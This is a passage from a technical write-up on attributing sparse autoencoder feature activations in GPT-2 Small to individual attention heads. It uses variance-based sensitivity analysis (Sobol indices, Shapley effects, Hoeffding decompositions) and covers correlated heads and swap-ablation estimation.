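The interaction share falls further when each head contributes on fewer tokens. At q = 0.01, the feature fires on 2% of tokens and the interaction share is 0.5%. Normally distributed contributions show the opposite pattern. Their tails are thin, so several moderately high contributions are more likely to reach a distant threshold together than one extreme contribution is alone. When each head contributes nothing on most tokens and a large amount on a few, one head usually reaches the threshold by itself.

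The total indices also differ from those in the table of 12 equal heads. Here each head has a first-order index of 48% and a total index of 52% at q = 0.1, so freezing one head removes little more than its own effect. A researcher could credit the heads separately without losing much. The linear credits would still be too large, because direct feature attribution (DFA) assigns 2 to a head that produces an activation of 1.

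We can't tell from a low firing rate or the number of contributing heads whether interactions matter. The three main heads behind the "Which" feature could each be enough to make it fire, or they could send weak signals that have to add up. Because these heads read from the same tokens, their outputs probably also vary together, which examples with independent outputs can't capture.

### A head that works by staying out of the way

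In another example, head 1 contributes 1 or 0 and head 2 independently contributes −1 or 0, with each value having probability one half. The bias is 0, so the feature fires only when head 1 contributes 1 and head 2 contributes 0.

On every token where the feature is on, head 2's contribution is zero, so DFA gives it no credit. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also give it none, because its contribution equals its baseline. But head 2 switches the feature off on half of the tokens where head 1 would have activated it. Each head has a first-order index of 1/3, and their interaction explains another 1/3 of the variance, so each has a total index of 2/3.

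This feature is equivalent to the one that needs both heads. If we add 1 to all of head 2's contributions and lower the bias to −1, head 2 contributes 1 or 0 and every activation stays the same. Moving a constant between a head and the bias doesn't change the Sobol indices, but it does change the DFA credit, which would rise from 0 to 1 for head 2 on active tokens.

Attributions computed only on active tokens will miss any suppressing head of this kind. On tokens where head 1 contributes 1 and head 2 contributes −1, the zero-baseline Shapley values are 1/2 and −1/2, so they detect the suppression.

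First-order indices can also miss a suppressor when the feature is rare. Suppose head 1 contributes 1 on only 2% of tokens, while head 2 still contributes −1 on half of them. The feature then fires on 1% of tokens. Head 1 alone explains 49.5% of the variance, head 2 alone explains 1%, and their interaction explains 49.5%. Head 2's first-order index is small because head 1 is usually off, so the feature rarely fires whatever head 2 does. Only head 2's total index, 50.5%, shows its importance, because it includes the interaction.

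### Whether a feature fires and how strongly

A researcher may care only about whether the feature is on. We can then replace the activation with a step, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the firing rate, and its Hermite coefficients are

b_k = He_(k−1)(t) × φ(t) / √(k!) for k = 1, 2, …

The linear share is φ(t)²/[p(1 − p)], since b_1 = φ(t).

Structural engineers use the same calculation to find which uncertain inputs determine whether a structure fails. Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, describe a standard approximation that converts the inputs to independent normal variables and replaces the boundary between safety and failure with a flat one. Failure then occurs when a weighted sum of these variables passes a threshold, and each squared weight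 is an input's share of the sum's variance. They use first-order indices to decide which input is most worth measuring, and total indices to decide which inputs can safely be held constant.

We can check the formula against an example in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012), which has a flat boundary and a failure probability of about 1.4%. The input that supplied 68% of the sum's variance had a first-order index of 25%, and the series for the step gives 26%. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) gives an exact expression for the closed variance of a step that also covers correlated normal inputs. It is the variance of the conditional probability of crossing the threshold, given the inputs in the set.

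A JumpReLU with cutoff θ is the sum of a ReLU and a step of height θ:

f = max(0, s − θ) + θ × (1 if s > θ, otherwise 0)

Let λ = θ/σ be the height of the jump in standard deviations of s, and let t = (θ − m)/σ be the distance from the mean to the cutoff. The Hermite coefficients then add up to a_k + λ b_k. With V for the ReLU's variance and μ = φ(t) − t Q(t) for its mean,

linear share = (p + λ φ(t))² / [V + 2λ μ(1 − p) + λ² p(1 − p)]

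The middle term in the denominator comes from the covariance between the ReLU and the step. When λ is zero, the formula gives the ReLU's linear share, and as λ grows, the result approaches the step's linear share. If the pre-activation averages zero, λ equals t, which is the case shown in the last column below.

| Firing rate | Linear share, ReLU | Linear share, step | Linear share, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
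| 50% | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 1.13% | 1.14% |

The step has a smaller linear share than the ReLU at a firing rate of 50% and a larger one at 10%, and the two are equal at about 35%. At 50%, the step discards the differences in size among active tokens, which is where the ReLU is linear. For a rare ReLU feature, much of the variance comes from a few unusually large activations, which require several heads to be high together. These activations matter less for the step because it gives every active token the same value.

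A rare JumpReLU feature behaves much like a step. At a firing rate of 1%, the jump is 2.33 standard deviations high, and active tokens exceed the cutoff by only 0.34 standard deviations on average. The feature is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step, and its linear share is slightly higher than that of either part because we add the two parts' coefficients before squaring.

Although a rare step leaves more variance to single heads than a rare ReLU does, its interactions can involve many more heads. Hoyt and Owen show that the step's mean dimension can grow with the square root of the number of inputs, while the ReLU's stays bounded. At t = 0, a head's total index for the step is four times the probability that redrawing its contribution at random moves the sum from above the threshold to below it. Adding up these indices gives a mean dimension of

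(4/π) × (sum over heads of arcsin √(r_j/2))

where r_j is head j's share of Var(s). For 12 equal heads this is 3.1, compared with 1.3 for the ReLU. For 144 equal heads it is 10.8, while the ReLU's remains below 1.47. A small head can change a step from 0 to 1 whenever the other heads leave the sum close enough to the threshold. With a ReLU, a small change in the sum can only cause an equally small change in the activation. JumpReLU features inherit the step's behaviour, so their individual heads can have large total indices even when each supplies little of Var(s).

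### Conditions for large and small interactions

Interactions are large when a feature is rare and no head can do much to make it fire alone. For an on/off feature with firing rate p, we can make this precise without assuming normal distributions. Suppose that, whatever head j contributes, the probability of firing never exceeds M. The conditional firing probability averages p, so its square averages at most M × p. Subtracting p² and dividing by p(1 − p) gives

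S_j ≤ (M − p)/(1 − p)

If a feature fires on 1% of tokens and knowing any one head's contribution never raises that probability above 5%, each first-order index is at most 4.04%. The first-order indices of twelve independent heads then sum to at most 48.5%, and interactions account for the rest of the variance. The feature that needs both heads reaches the limit. At q = 0.1, knowing that one head is on raises the firing probability from 1% to 10%, and each first-order index is 9/99. For a ReLU, the same argument gives S_j ≤ μ(M − μ)/Var(f), where μ is the average activation and M is now the highest average activation that any contribution from head j can produce.

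The bound is easy to apply when each head takes two values equally often. Knowing a head's value can then at most double the probability of firing, so no head can make a rare feature likely by itself. *Fourier level inequalities on the discrete cube via complex hypercontractivity* (2026) gives a theorem for such inputs, the level-1 inequality, which says that the variances of the first-order terms add up to at most 2p² log(1/p) for any on/off function. Dividing by the total variance, p(1 − p), limits the first-order share to 9.3% at a firing rate of 1% and 1.4% at 0.1%. For a step with many small normal contributions, the shares are 7.2% and 1.1%. *Biased halfspaces, noise sensitivity, and local Chernoff inequalities* (2017) shows that the inequality is tight up to a constant factor for thresholded sums in which no input has much influence.

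The same work on level inequalities gives limits for larger groups of heads. At a firing rate of 0.1%, pairs can explain at most 35% of the variance. Together with the limit for single heads, this leaves at least 63% for groups of three or more. The heads that could each fire a feature alone escape these limits because they were on for only 10% of tokens. Unlike a head that is on half of the time, a head that is rarely on can be strong evidence that a rare feature is on.

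Bounded contributions can make interactions larger than the normal formula predicts. In one of Hoyt and Owen's examples, the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and a ReLU fires only when their sum is within 1 of its maximum. With five inputs, one per head, the feature fires with probability 1/120 (0.83%), and the first-order indices add up to 5.6%, compared with 8.6% for five equal normal contributions at the same firing rate. The mean dimension in this example is 3.1, so a typical interaction involves more than half of the heads.

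Interactions are small when the pre-activation rarely falls below the threshold. If it never does, a ReLU feature is exactly a sum of head contributions, and independent heads have no interactions, whatever their distributions. For normal contributions, Hoyt and Owen's bound on the mean dimension is 1.041 when the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean. The mean dimension is at least 1 plus the interaction share, so interactions explain at most 4.1% of the variance. But such a feature fires on 98% of tokens, which is unusual for an SAE feature.

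Interactions are also small for rare features if one head supplies nearly all the variation that affects the activation, or if each firing usually comes from a single head. Neither condition requires normal distributions, but calculating how dominant the strong head must be requires the normal formula. At a firing rate of 1%, a head that supplies 94% of Var(s) still leaves about a fifth of the activation's variance to interactions. The ranking of ReLU and step features by linear share and every percentage in the table of 12 equal heads also depend on the normal assumption.

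In all these cases, we assume that the heads are independent. Adding many small independent contributions usually brings their sum closer to a normal distribution, but the normal approximation is least reliable far from the mean, where a rare feature's threshold lies. So before applying the formula to a rare feature, we would need to check the tail of s and whether individual heads can reach the threshold on their own.

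What a feature represents also doesn't show whether interactions between heads are large. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that predicts "half" in phrases such as "three and a half". They were surprised to find it in an attention layer because it seems to require a logical AND, for instance that the current token is "and" and the previous one is a number. If one head detected each condition and the SAE's threshold combined them, the interaction could be large. But a single head can also compute the AND without any interaction between heads, since the current token affects where it attends and the earlier token affects what it copies.

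## Heads whose outputs are correlated

The indices in the last two sections assume that the heads' contributions vary independently. In that case, what we can predict about the feature from a head's output matches what would happen to the feature if we changed that output. When heads are correlated, these are different quantities, and the choice between them can completely change each head's credit.

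### Why heads vary together

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so one property of a text can affect many of them at once. An earlier example had two heads that were each on for half of the tokens in computer code and a tenth of the tokens in news articles. If the heads are independent within each kind of text, and a dataset contains equal amounts of both kinds, each head is on for 30% of all tokens. Both are on for 13%, compared with 9% if they were independent overall. Their correlation is 0.19, although neither head affects the other.

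Heads can also do similar work, as do the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small and the three main heads behind the "Which" feature. Correlations can be negative too, for instance when one head partly cancels another's output.

Even moderate correlations change the indices a lot. Take the feature that fires only when both of its heads are on, with each head on for 10% of tokens. If the heads are independent, they are on together for 1% of tokens, and each has a first-order index of 9%. If they are on together for 5% of tokens, the feature fires half the time when head 1 is on, and each first-order index rises to 47%. If they are on together for 8% of tokens, each index is 78%, and the two add up to 157%.

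The formula for normal contributions still works if we read r as the share of Var(s) that a set of heads predicts, which now includes what the set predicts about the other heads' contributions. For 12 equal heads and a firing rate of 1%, the first-order indices added up to 6.4% under independence. If every pair of heads has a correlation of 0.2, each head predicts 27% of Var(s) instead of 8%, and the first-order indices add up to 38%.

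### What fails in the ANOVA

The problem does not come from the threshold. Owen and Prieur demonstrate it with a weighted sum of two standard normal inputs that have correlation ρ. With equal weights, this is the sum of two head contributions, c_1 + c_2. Since c_2 averages ρ × c_1 once we know c_1, the usual recipe gives the terms

f_1 = (1 + ρ) c_1

f_2 = (1 + ρ) c_2

f_12 = −ρ (c_1 + c_2)

Each head's term includes the part of the other head's output that it predicts, and the pair's term subtracts what was counted twice. A plain sum therefore appears to contain an interaction. At ρ = 0.5, the three terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, but the variance of the sum is only 3. The difference of −2.25 comes from the covariances between the terms, which are no longer orthogonal.

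In this example, each head has a first-order index of 75% and a total index of 25%. A first-order index cannot exceed the total index when the inputs are independent, but it can when they are correlated. The total index then measures only what a head adds once we know all the others, and two heads that carry similar information each add little. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, work out when the first-order index is larger for two normal inputs. If the inputs affect the sum in the same direction, any positive correlation is enough.

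### Hierarchically orthogonal terms

One way to handle correlated heads is to relax the orthogonality requirement. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) requires two terms to be orthogonal only when one term's group of inputs contains the other's. With two heads, the pair's term must be orthogonal to each head's term, but the heads' terms may be correlated with each other. For c_1 + c_2, this gives the expected terms, c_1 and c_2, with no interaction.

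For two heads, the researchers calculate the terms iteratively. They guess head 2's term and subtract it from the activation. Head 1's term is the average of the remainder given head 1's contribution, minus the overall mean. They then subtract head 1's term from the activation, update head 2's term in the same way, and repeat. The procedure converges unless one input is an exact function of the other. The interaction is the part of the activation that the two terms don't explain.

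A term's generalised index is its variance plus its covariances with the other terms, divided by the variance of f. These indices add up to one. In a test on X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2 with dependent inputs, the generalised indices were 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, while estimates of the ordinary Sobol indices added up to 1.7. The table applies the same definitions to the feature that needs both heads.

| Tokens with both heads on | 1% (independent) | 5% | 8% |
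|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index of each head | 9% | 47% | 78% |
| Total index of each head | 91% | 53% | 22% |
| Generalised index of each head | 9% | 33% | 44% |
| Generalised index of the pair | 82% | 34% | 12% |

The feature requires both heads in the last column just as it does in the first. Its interaction share is smaller there only because the heads are usually on together, so either one predicts the activation fairly well.

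Generalised indices can also be zero or negative for heads that matter. For a sum without a threshold, they equal the covariance shares introduced for the pre-activation. For example, if two contributions have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of −0.5, the first head's index is zero, and a stronger negative correlation makes it negative. Owen and Prieur object that an input with no effect would then rank above one that the function depends on. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, suggest reporting the variance and covariance parts separately, which would at least reveal this cancellation. They consider the effect of this split on the conclusions an open problem.

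The decomposition also requires a condition on how the inputs are distributed. For every way of dividing the heads into two groups u and v, there must be a constant M above zero such that

p(c) ≥ M × p(c_u) × p(c_v)

where p is the probability density. In other words, no combination of contributions may be too much rarer than it would be if the two groups were independent. Correlated normal contributions violate this. With a correlation of 0.5, the combination of one head three standard deviations above its mean and the other three below is about 7,000 times rarer than under independence, and the ratio grows without limit further out. The condition also fails if two heads are each sometimes on but never on together.

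### Weaker conditions

*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that a unique decomposition of this kind exists under two conditions. The first is that no group of inputs is an exact function of another group. This excludes duplicate heads, as well as a head whose contribution is always −3 times another's.

The second condition limits how strongly the groups of heads depend on each other. For each pair of groups, we find the highest correlation between any function of one and any function of the other, after removing whatever depends only on the heads they share. The matrix with ones on its diagonal and the negatives of these correlations elsewhere must be positive definite. For two normal contributions, the highest correlation is |ρ|, so the condition holds unless they are perfectly correlated. It therefore covers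 Owen and Prieur's example, which the density condition excludes.

The second condition can become strict as the number of heads grows. Suppose n normal contributions all have the same pairwise correlation ρ. The part of the matrix for single heads is positive definite only if (n − 1) × |ρ| is below 1. For 12 heads, |ρ| has to be below about 0.09. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a decomposition may still exist at higher correlations.

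Il Idrissi and colleagues divide each term's share of the variance into two parts. The structural part is the term's own variance. The correlative part is its covariance with terms for other groups, where neither group contains the other. Only the correlative part can be negative. In the table's middle column, each head's 33% consists of a structural 23% and a correlative 10%, while the pair's 34% is entirely structural.

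Il Idrissi and colleagues solve the case of two on/off inputs exactly, but they name estimation as the first main obstacle to using the indices in practice. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) aims to extend the exact approach to any number of on/off inputs. For continuous inputs, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) decomposes a model made of decision trees. For an SAE feature, this method would describe trees fitted to the feature, which only approximate it. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls computing the decomposition "a difficult and open problem".

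### Shapley effects and unused heads

Shapley effects don't depend on whether a decomposition exists. They require only the closed index of each set of heads, which is defined for any distribution. Adding a head to a set never reduces the variance that the set explains, so no Shapley effect is negative. Owen and Prieur even calculate them for inputs that never occur together. In their example, the inputs are whether a sea turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs, and the output is its weight. Suppose one head is on for 20% of tokens and another for 10%, never on the same token, and either one makes a feature fire with an activation of 1. Their Shapley effects are 66% and 34% of the feature's variance.

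However, Shapley effects can credit an input that the function doesn't use. Suppose f = x_1, and x_2 is another standard normal input with correlation ρ to x_1. Alone, x_1 explains all of the variance and x_2 explains ρ². If x_2 joins first, it adds ρ², and if it joins second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley effect is therefore

(ρ² + 0)/2 = ρ²/2

At a correlation of 0.8, the unused input x_2 receives 32% of the credit. Iooss and Prieur point out that the Sobol indices make this visible, because x_2 has a first-order index of ρ² and a total index of zero. The zero means that the other inputs are enough to calculate the output.

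When head outputs are correlated, the credit a head gets depends on whether we treat the inputs as the heads' contributions to the feature or as their full outputs. Suppose a feature's encoder weights for one head are all zero. That head's contribution is always zero, so it gets no credit if the inputs are contributions. But if the inputs are full outputs, it gets credit for any information it shares with heads whose weights are not zero. When the heads are independent, both choices give the same indices.

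Using contributions only partly solves the problem, because rescaling an input leaves its Shapley effect unchanged, as Owen and Prieur show. Suppose there are only two heads, their contributions have a correlation of 0.8, and one head's encoder weights are tiny but not zero. That head's Shapley effect is about 32%. It stays there as the weights shrink, then drops to zero when they reach zero. A change in the weights too small to affect any activation could therefore move about a third of the credit.

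Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, also found that Shapley effects can credit an unused input when the output is whether a sum exceeds a threshold. They added an unused input correlated with the most important of three others, and its credit rose as the correlation approached 1 or −1. They advise checking the correlations and removing unused inputs first.

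Proportional marginal effects, the alternative to equal splitting, avoid this problem. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) shows that they always give zero credit to an unused input. In the two-head example, the head with tiny weights gets only a tiny share. They are therefore the better choice if credit should depend on what the encoder reads. Shapley effects make more sense if we want to know which heads carry the relevant information, whether or not the feature uses them.

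Estimates of Shapley effects also need checking. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss estimated them for a model of a river that floods in 0.45% of cases, using the nearest data points to approximate conditional averages. The length of the river stretch received about 12% of the credit, which they attributed to interactions. But the length varies by at most 10 metres in 5,000, which changes the water level by only a few millimetres. It is correlated only with the river's width, which also varies little. The 12% is more likely an error from the estimation method, and the same kind of error could affect estimates for rare features.

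### What a head reveals and what it changes

The product distribution removes the correlations by drawing each head's output from a different random token. Each head keeps its own distribution of outputs, but the heads are now independent, so the ordinary ANOVA and its Sobol indices apply without further conditions. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues use these indices, rescaled to the variance in the original data, to define "pure interaction effects".

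This changes the question from an observational one (how often the feature fires when a head is on) to an interventional one (how often it fires if we switch the head on). In the example where both heads are on for 5% of tokens, the feature fires on 50% of the tokens where head 1 is on. But if we switch head 1 on at a random token, the feature fires only if head 2 is also on, which has a 10% probability. Under the product distribution, the heads' first-order indices are 9% each and their interaction accounts for 82%, whichever column of the table describes the real data, and a head that the feature doesn't use always gets zero.

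This intervention is possible in practice because heads in the same layer don't depend on each other's outputs. The result depends on the encoder's weights, its threshold and each head's own range of outputs.

The disadvantage is that many of the combinations would never occur in the model. If two heads both copy information about the current token, the product distribution can combine one head's output for "black" with the other's for "seven". The encoder still returns an activation, but the SAE was never trained on such inputs, and the activation may be irrelevant to how the model processes text.

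Removing correlations also changes how often the feature fires. In the earlier example of 12 equal heads with pairwise correlations of 0.2 and a firing rate of 1%, the heads' contributions tend to rise together, so the variance of their sum is 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were independent. Under the product distribution, the threshold is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.3, and the feature fires on about one token in 63,000. The first-order indices add up to 38% on the real data and less than 0.1% under the product distribution, and each figure is correct for its own distribution.

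Some options fall between these extremes. Replacing one head's output at a time breaks that head's correlations with the others but preserves the correlations among the rest. Swapping outputs only between similar tokens preserves more of the correlations but introduces an error, which the next section bounds.

### Correlation created by selecting active tokens

Even if heads' contributions are independent over a whole dataset, they become correlated on the tokens where the feature is active. On those tokens, the contributions must add up to more than the threshold, so if one is lower, the others have to add up to more. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

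For n independent normal heads that contribute equally to Var(s), we can calculate the correlation exactly. Let t again be the threshold in standard deviations above the mean, and let λ = φ(t)/Q(t), the average standardised pre-activation on active tokens. The variance of s on active tokens is a fraction v of its variance over all tokens:

v = 1 + tλ − λ²

At a firing rate of 1%, t is 2.33, λ is 2.67 and v is 0.097. Each contribution is 1/n of the sum plus a remainder that is independent of the sum, and selecting active tokens affects only the first part. If each contribution has a variance of 1 over all tokens, its variance on active tokens is 1 − (1 − v)/n, and the covariance between any two contributions is −(1 − v)/n. Dividing the second by the first gives

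correlation = −(1 − v)/(n − 1 + v)

This is −0.82 for two heads and −0.08 for every pair among 12 heads. The threshold alone produces the first value, but a researcher who saw it could easily conclude that the heads compensate for each other.

The second value is small, but a layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs, and together their covariances cancel most of the variance. On active tokens, the variances of the 12 contributions add up to 9.5 times the variance of their sum. With two heads, the factor is 5.7. Dividing each head's variance by that of the activation would therefore give shares that total several hundred per cent.

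Measuring how well each head predicts the activation has the opposite problem. With two heads, a straight-line fit to either head's contribution alone explains only 9% of the activation's variance on active tokens. A ReLU activation is exactly the sum of the contributions and the bias wherever the feature is on, so the remaining 82% is not an interaction.

Covariance shares do better here. If the contributions are independent and normal, the slope of c_j against s is the same above and below the threshold, so each head's covariance share on active tokens equals its share over the whole dataset. The two shares can differ for other distributions. In an earlier example, head A contributed 1 or −1, and the feature fired only on the 1% of tokens where head B contributed 8. Head B is constant on those tokens, so head A gets 100% of the credit there, even though head B alone explains 94% of the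 activation's variance over the whole dataset.

These numbers correspond to two kinds of analysis that Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss distinguish. Target sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that determine whether a threshold is crossed, and conditional sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that matter once it has been. They note that conditioning on the output changes the distribution of the inputs. Head A determines how strongly the feature fires, but detecting that head B determines whether it fires requires including the inactive tokens.

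## Estimating the indices by swapping head outputs

For a trained model, we have recorded head outputs but no formula for their distribution, so we have to estimate the Sobol indices by sampling. The standard method keeps some inputs, redraws the others at random and compares the function's values before and after. To redraw an attention head, we replace its output with its output on another token. Interpretability researchers call this intervention swap ablation, resample ablation or interchange.

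### Keeping some heads and redrawing the others

Statisticians call the method pick-freeze. Suppose the heads vary independently. We draw a contribution for every head and compute the activation f. We then keep the contributions of a set of heads, redraw all the others and compute a second activation, f′. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) states the identity behind the method:

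closed index of the set = Cov(f, f′) / Var(f)

The two activations, f and f′, share only the outputs of the heads in the set. Given those outputs, f and f′ are independent draws with the same average, so their covariance equals the variance of that average. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that this is useful in practice because a covariance is easy to estimate from samples.

For the total index, we redraw only head j and keep the rest. Michiel Jansen published the usual formula in 1999:

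T_j = average of (f − f′)² / (2 Var(f))

The formula divides by 2 because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. With the other heads fixed, f and f′ are two such draws, so half the average squared change is the variance that head j still causes.

We can check this on the example where three heads contribute 3, 2 and 1, each on half of the tokens, and the bias is −4. Redrawing head 3 matters only if heads 1 and 2 are both on, which has probability 1/4. In that case, half of the redraws switch head 3 on or off, changing the activation by 1, so the average squared change is 1/8. Dividing half of that by the variance of f, which is 31/64, gives T_3 = 4/31, or 13%, as before.

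The matching formula for first-order indices keeps head j and redraws every other head:

S_j = 1 − average of (f − f′)² / (2 Var(f))

The index would be 1 if head j completely determined the activation, because f and f′ would be equal, and 0 if head j had no effect by itself, because f and f′ would differ as much as two unrelated draws.

### The calculation for one layer

For an SAE on one layer's head outputs, the whole calculation takes five steps.

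1. Run the model over a dataset and record each head's contribution c_j at every token. The result is a table with one row per token and one column per head.
2. Shuffle each column separately to make table A, then shuffle each column again to make table B. The heads are now independent, as in the product distribution.
3. For each head j, copy table A and replace column j with column j of table B. Call the result A_j.
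4. In every table, add up each row, add the bias and apply the threshold.
5. Compare A with A_j to get T_j, since they differ only in column j. Compare B with A_j to get S_j, since they share only column j.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe this arrangement of tables for computer simulations, and Fel and colleagues used it for their image masks. With N rows and n heads, it requires N × (n + 2) evaluations of the function, or 1.4 million for 12 heads and 100,000 rows. A laptop can do all of them in seconds because each evaluation here is a sum and a comparison, rather than a full run of a simulation or an image classifier.

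One pass through the model is also enough for every feature of the SAE. In GPT-2 Small, the head outputs of a layer come to 768 numbers per token. If we store those, we can calculate the contributions to any feature from its encoder weights. For a JumpReLU feature, only the rule in step 4 changes. With TopK, we have to compute the pre-activations of all features for each recombined row, because they determine the cutoff, but we don't have to run the model again.

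The results describe the product distribution, so it helps to compare the feature's firing rate in the original table with its rate in table A. If shuffling changes the rate a lot, the indices describe behavior quite different from the feature's behavior in the model.

A researcher who swaps heads inside the model must also swap their outputs before the output matrix mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was supposed to set one head of GPT-2 Small to zero. The code instead changed a slice of the attention layer's output, after the heads had been mixed. On a copying task, the effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The table of contributions avoids this error because it uses the head outputs before they are mixed.

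### Swapping one head on real tokens

Most swap experiments skip the shuffling. They replace one head's output on a real token with its output on a donor token and leave the other heads unchanged. When heads are correlated, skipping the shuffling changes the result, and so does the choice of donor.

The table shows three ways of applying Jansen's formula to head 1 for the earlier feature, which fires only when two heads are both on. Each head is on for 10% of tokens. The last column uses only donors where head 2 has the same output as on the original token.

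| Tokens with both heads on | All columns shuffled | Real tokens, random donors | Real tokens, donors matched on head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 541% | 99% |
| 1% (independent) | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 5% | 91% | 53% | 53% |
| 8% | 91% | 50% | 22% |

Shuffling the head outputs gives the total index under the product distribution, and using matched donors gives it under the real distribution. Using random donors on real tokens gives the total index under neither distribution, because the formula then compares a real combination of head outputs with a recombined one.

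An index above 100% is impossible for independent heads. In the first row, the heads are rarely on together in real text, so the swap often creates a combination that fires the feature, while the variance on real tokens is tiny. A value above 100% is therefore a sign that the swaps have left the model's usual range, but a value below 100% doesn't show that they have stayed within it. The 50% in the last row looks plausible but is far from both of the indices it might stand for.

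### Shapley effects from random orders

Exact Shapley effects for 12 heads require the closed indices of all 4,096 sets, so 100,000 rows take about 410 million evaluations. That is feasible when each evaluation is a short sum, but it would not be with many more heads.

Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, samples orders of the heads instead. For each row, we replace table A's contributions with table B's one head at a time, in a random order. After each replacement, we measure the squared distance between the current activation and the original one, and credit the head just replaced with half the increase. Averaging these credits over rows and dividing by Var(f) gives the Shapley effects.

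In the three-head example, suppose all heads are on in A's row and off in B's. If we replace head 1 first, the activation falls from 2 to 0, so head 1 gets half of 4, or 2, and the others get nothing. In the order 3, 2, 1, the activation falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0, so head 3 gets 0.5, head 2 gets 1.5 and head 1 gets nothing. The credits for a row always add up to half the squared difference between its two activations, which averages to the variance of f.

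Each row takes n + 1 evaluations, or 13 for 12 heads. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* gives the number of evaluations for an earlier method that estimates each closed index separately. With one pair of evaluations per index, that method takes 22 per order, plus a separate sample for the variance. Goda's estimates are unbiased for independent inputs, and the same sample gives their standard errors. The number of evaluations grows linearly with the number of heads, so Goda's method would work for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small if we could write the feature as a function of their outputs.

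### Features that rarely fire

If a feature fires on 0.1% of recombined rows, a table of 100,000 rows contains about 100 firings, and all the information about the activation's variance comes from them. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10^−r to within 10% takes about 10^(r+2) samples.

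Small first-order indices are even harder to estimate. Suppose an on/off feature fires on 0.1% of 100,000 rows and a head's first-order index is 0.1%. The feature fires in about 100 rows of table B and about 100 rows of table A_j, but almost never in the same row of both. Jansen's formula depends on the number of rows where the feature fires in only one table. That number is about 200 with a standard error of 14, which gives the index an error of around 7 percentage points. The covariance formula uses the number of rows where the feature fires in both tables, which is 0.2 on average, and its error is about half a percentage point. This error is still larger than the index, but the estimate is precise enough to show that the head explains very little alone.

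For a one-layer feature, the simplest way to get more firings is to shuffle again. Using a hundred times as many rows gives 10,000 firings and takes little compute. But repeated shuffling reuses the same tokens. If a head makes a large contribution on only five tokens in the dataset, we can't learn how often it does so in other text by recombining them. To estimate the uncertainty, we should therefore resample the original texts and repeat the whole calculation.

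Importance sampling draws high contributions more often than they occur and gives them less weight. In the feature that needs both heads, each head is on for 10% of tokens, so the feature fires on 1% of recombinations. If we draw each head as on half the time, it fires on 25%. Weighting each firing by (0.1/0.5)², or 0.04, recovers the true rate of 1%. Subset sampling finds combinations that pass a lower threshold and searches near them for combinations that pass a higher one, raising the threshold in stages until it reaches the feature's own.

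If we only care about whether the feature fires, we can also work backwards from the firings. Monteiro and colleagues give this formula for a feature with firing rate p:

S_j = p / (1 − p) × Var(density of c_j among firings / density of c_j overall)

The ratio measures how much more common a contribution is when the feature is on than across all rows. In the same two-head feature, head 1 is on in every row where the feature fires but in only 10% of all rows, so the ratio is 10 when head 1 is on and 0 when it is off. The variance of the ratio is 9, and S_1 = (0.01/0.99) × 9, or about 9%, as before.

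According to *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023), indices of this kind require almost no extra computation once we have a sample of firings. The same approach gives total indices only when there are few inputs, because each total index requires estimating the joint density of all the other heads. Monteiro and colleagues extend it to Shapley effects for more than ten correlated inputs, though the result still depends on how well the chosen estimator handles high-dimensional densities.

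### Features several layers later

We can use the table of contributions because the heads of one layer feed directly into the SAE. If the SAE is several layers later, the layers in between transform the swapped outputs, and we have to run the model for every swap.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, activation patching, as three runs. The first records the activations on the original prompt, the second records them on another prompt, and the third repeats one of these runs with a single component's activation taken from the other. Estimating total indices for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small from 500 pairs of prompts would take 72,000 patched runs, plus the runs that record the activations. Heads in later layers also respond to the swap, so the index includes the swapped head's indirect effects as well as its direct effect.

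Sampling error matters more with so few runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact patching effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on a task about names, and found that a connection's effect varied a lot between inputs of the same kind. They recommend routinely resampling the inputs and reporting how much the results change.

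### Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition

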